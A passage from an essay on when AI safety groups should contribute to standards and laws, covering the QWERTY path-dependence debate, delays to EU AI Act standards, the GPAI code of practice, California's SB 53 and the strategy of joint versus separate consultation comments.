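The worse of the two formats becomes the standard 40 per cent of the time if both start even, and 60 per cent of the time if it starts with a lead of four companies. Changing the result later is expensive. If the formats are equally good and one leads by 40 companies, a company that prefers the trailing format would still need more than 30.5 units in compensation to choose it.

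The model leaves out some of the ways people avoid bad choices. In the model, companies can't wait to see which format wins, and nobody promotes either one. In practice, a standards committee can compare both formats before most companies have chosen. The model better describes the habits that form before a committee starts work, though a committee may well begin with whatever format most companies already use.

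#### The QWERTY dispute

The usual historical example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably at most about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival machines soon avoided the jamming problem, and some had a more sensible layout.

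Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers used QWERTY. Employers then wanted machines typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout employers had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists couldn't easily retrain. By the mid-1890s, the industry was settling on QWERTY just as the technical reason for it was disappearing. David thought this was the wrong choice, partly because US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that a later layout, Dvorak, would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

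In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic research and the early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. In the ergonomic studies, Dvorak was only about 2 to 6 per cent faster. If QWERTY, the best-known example of a lasting mistake in setting a standard, may not have been much of a mistake, the evidence that such mistakes are common is thin.

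Both sides accept that QWERTY lasted, but they disagree about how much better the world would be with another keyboard. Before a safety group hurries to contribute to a standard, it needs to estimate how much better the world would be with its version. If the committee would write a fairly good logging clause without help, the group's version may last for decades and still make little difference.

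#### Standards that committees revise

Technical standards should be easier to change than keyboard layouts because a committee can revise a clause for everyone at once. CEN and CENELEC normally review a standard within five years, and under the fast-track plan JTC 21 starts on the next version as soon as the first appears.

By then, however, companies will have invested in the first edition, perhaps by training auditors, buying software and signing contracts that use its definitions. As with David's typists, it helps to ask who would have to relearn something if the clause changed. A new field in a log may need only a software update, while a new definition of a serious incident could make years of records hard to compare.

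Suppose a standard's first edition lasts three years, its second lasts five, and a good clause is worth 10 units for each year it is in force. If the committee accepts the clause for the first edition and keeps it in the second, it is worth 80 units. If a group misses the first edition but has an 80 per cent chance of getting the clause into the second, the late clause is worth 40 on average, so being on time adds 40. If that chance is only 20 per cent because companies have become attached to the old clause, the late clause is worth 10 and being on time adds 70.

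### What happened when Europe moved its deadline

The AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement, were due to begin in August 2026. Companies were supposed to have standards to follow by then, but the committee writing them fell behind. *What happened*, by the standards writer adamleonsmith, lists several reasons for the delay, including the complexity of the work, the need for agreement in a very large committee, and requirements that no existing international standard covered.

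The fast-track plan of October 2025 aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, still after August. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the plan could undermine consensus. People were already suggesting that the EU delay parts of the law instead.

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delaying some duties to leave time for the standards. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that the duties for high-risk uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

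#### Work that was already finished

One standard, EN 18286, was ready about two weeks before the postponement took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard supporting the AI Act. It covers how a company manages the quality of its AI systems, including documentation and control throughout a system's life.

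According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission lists a published standard in the EU's Official Journal after checking that it matches the law. Authorities then presume that companies following the standard meet the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission listed EN 18286 in October 2026, more than 13 months before the duties it supports begin.

Companies can use the standard voluntarily in the meantime, and the next edition can fix any problems they find. But the drafters no longer needed to finish by the summer of 2026. If they accepted a weaker clause to save three months, they gave up quality for time they turned out not to need.

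The delay also permanently reduces the number of systems the standard affects. Under the amended law, systems put into service before the new dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly. Suppose companies put 100 high-risk systems into service each month and never significantly change the design of half of them. A 16-month delay would then leave 800 systems permanently outside the rules.

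#### Work that had not begun

A later legal deadline, like a postponed model release, helps people who would have missed the original date and makes work that would have met it easier to replace. If two teams are both ready by the new date, finishing first matters only if it let others use the results sooner.

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) shows that the logging standard was still a draft in July 2026, so a group with a new clause to propose may have gained time. But the group should plan around the committee's timetable rather than December 2027, when companies have to follow the law, because the committee could settle the text a year earlier.

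Some topics have to wait longer. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new proposals unrelated to the standards the Commission had requested. Work on a new proposal can begin only after the responsible working group has resolved the Enquiry comments on the requested standards. If the committee uses its extra time for that work, other topics will be delayed further. A group hoping for a new standard on swarms of AI agents could use the wait to run experiments and find supporters, but it would be too early to polish the wording of a text because nobody is ready to discuss it.

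### The general-purpose AI code

The EU used a faster process for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Independent experts wrote a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each. The final text appeared in July 2025, more than two months after its target date.

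When there are several rounds of comments, missing one matters less. A group that wasn't ready in November could still respond in March, although by then it was easier to improve an existing commitment than to add a new one. The drafting finished late, but there was no further public draft, so a group without direct contact with the drafters had its last good opportunity to contribute about four months before publication.

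Late work could still help explain the code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how companies should interpret Commitment 8, which concerns who within a company manages serious risks. It requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report analyses the legal meaning of these terms, compares them with good practice in other dangerous industries, and provides a checklist. Fifteen months after drafting ended, researchers could still influence how companies meet the commitment, but they could not add a fifth kind of responsibility to the code.

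### How California's law leaves room for late work

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Many of its details depend on the officials who carry it out. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identify three choices that officials still have to make:

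- which companies the policy should cover;
- how detailed the safety frameworks should be;
- how to sort incident reports, so that the most serious get attention first.

Ziosi and colleagues expect these early choices to shape how California manages AI risks for years. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks, so other states may copy the details too. As with Arthur's technologies, each state that copies a rule gives others more reason to do the same. OpenAI's Lehane calls the next step "reverse federalism", in which states converge on common safeguards that Congress later turns into national law.

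Suppose a group that studies AI accidents had a 10 per cent chance of getting a clause worth 100 units into SB 53, but finished its work after the law passed. It may now have a 40 per cent chance of improving how officials sort reports, which would be worth 40 units. The late project is worth 16 units on average, compared with 10 for the original. Late work could be more valuable in this way if officials urgently need technical help and most campaigners have moved on to the next bill. If the group had finished on time, it could have tried both.

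Officials can only decide what the law leaves open. In July 2025, lawmakers amended SB 53 to require outside evaluators, but they removed the requirement before the final version. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, companies now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Officials can make that disclosure more informative through better guidance, but they can't use guidance to require an evaluation.

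The law provides a way to reopen some decisions. An earlier version let California's attorney general write further rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that in the final version, the Department of Technology makes recommendations to the legislature instead. This route is weaker because lawmakers can ignore the recommendations, but it gives researchers somewhere to send evidence that wasn't available in 2025.

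Two of the California bills Lehane endorsed concern the people who would check AI companies. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would set rules on the registration, independence, transparency and accountability of AI auditors. Both had passed the legislature by 9 September 2026 and were on their way to the governor.

Bills like these leave many technical questions for later, such as what an assessor must be able to test and whether an auditor can also sell advice to the company it audits. Work on these questions comes too late for the bills but may be early for the next law. If California later makes outside evaluation compulsory, lawmakers will probably start with the assessors and definitions that already exist.

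### When to submit one comment and when to submit several

Several safety groups may notice the same gap in a draft standard and have to decide whether to comment separately. During the Enquiry, a comment has to go through a national standards body before the working group can accept it. Separate submissions make it more likely that the comment reaches the working group, because one national body may forward a comment that another drops. But they can also make acceptance harder if the working group receives several different wordings and has limited time to discuss them.

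Suppose four groups work in different countries, and each national body independently has a 50 per cent chance of forwarding a comment. The working group has a 20 per cent chance of accepting the idea if it receives competing versions, and 35 per cent if it receives one well-supported text. These figures are invented to show how forwarding and acceptance interact.

| What the groups do | Chance that the idea reaches the working group | Chance that the working group then accepts it | Overall chance |
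|---|---|---|---|
| Submit four different texts in four countries | 93.8% | 20% | 18.8% |
| Submit one joint text in one country | 50% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Submit the same joint text in all four countries | 93.8% | 35% | 32.8% |

The best plan is to agree on the wording and submit it through every available body. Each group can add its own evidence so the experts don't mistake the comments for a form letter. A hospital group might describe a fault that went unnoticed because there was no log, and a security group might show how the missing records would have revealed an attack.

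A joint text takes time to negotiate, and the consultation has a closing date. If the groups have less than about a 57 per cent chance of agreeing in time, and would otherwise submit nothing, they would do better to submit four separate texts. They can avoid this risk if each group writes its own short comment before the talks begin.

Separate comments are also better when nobody yet knows which solution is best. If four groups commit to one definition early, they may all repeat the same mistake, and the drafters will never see the alternatives. When there are several rounds of comments, as with the code of practice, the groups can send different proposals on the first draft and see which ones the drafters take seriously. Then they can agree on a joint text for the last draft, when the drafters mainly need wording they can use.
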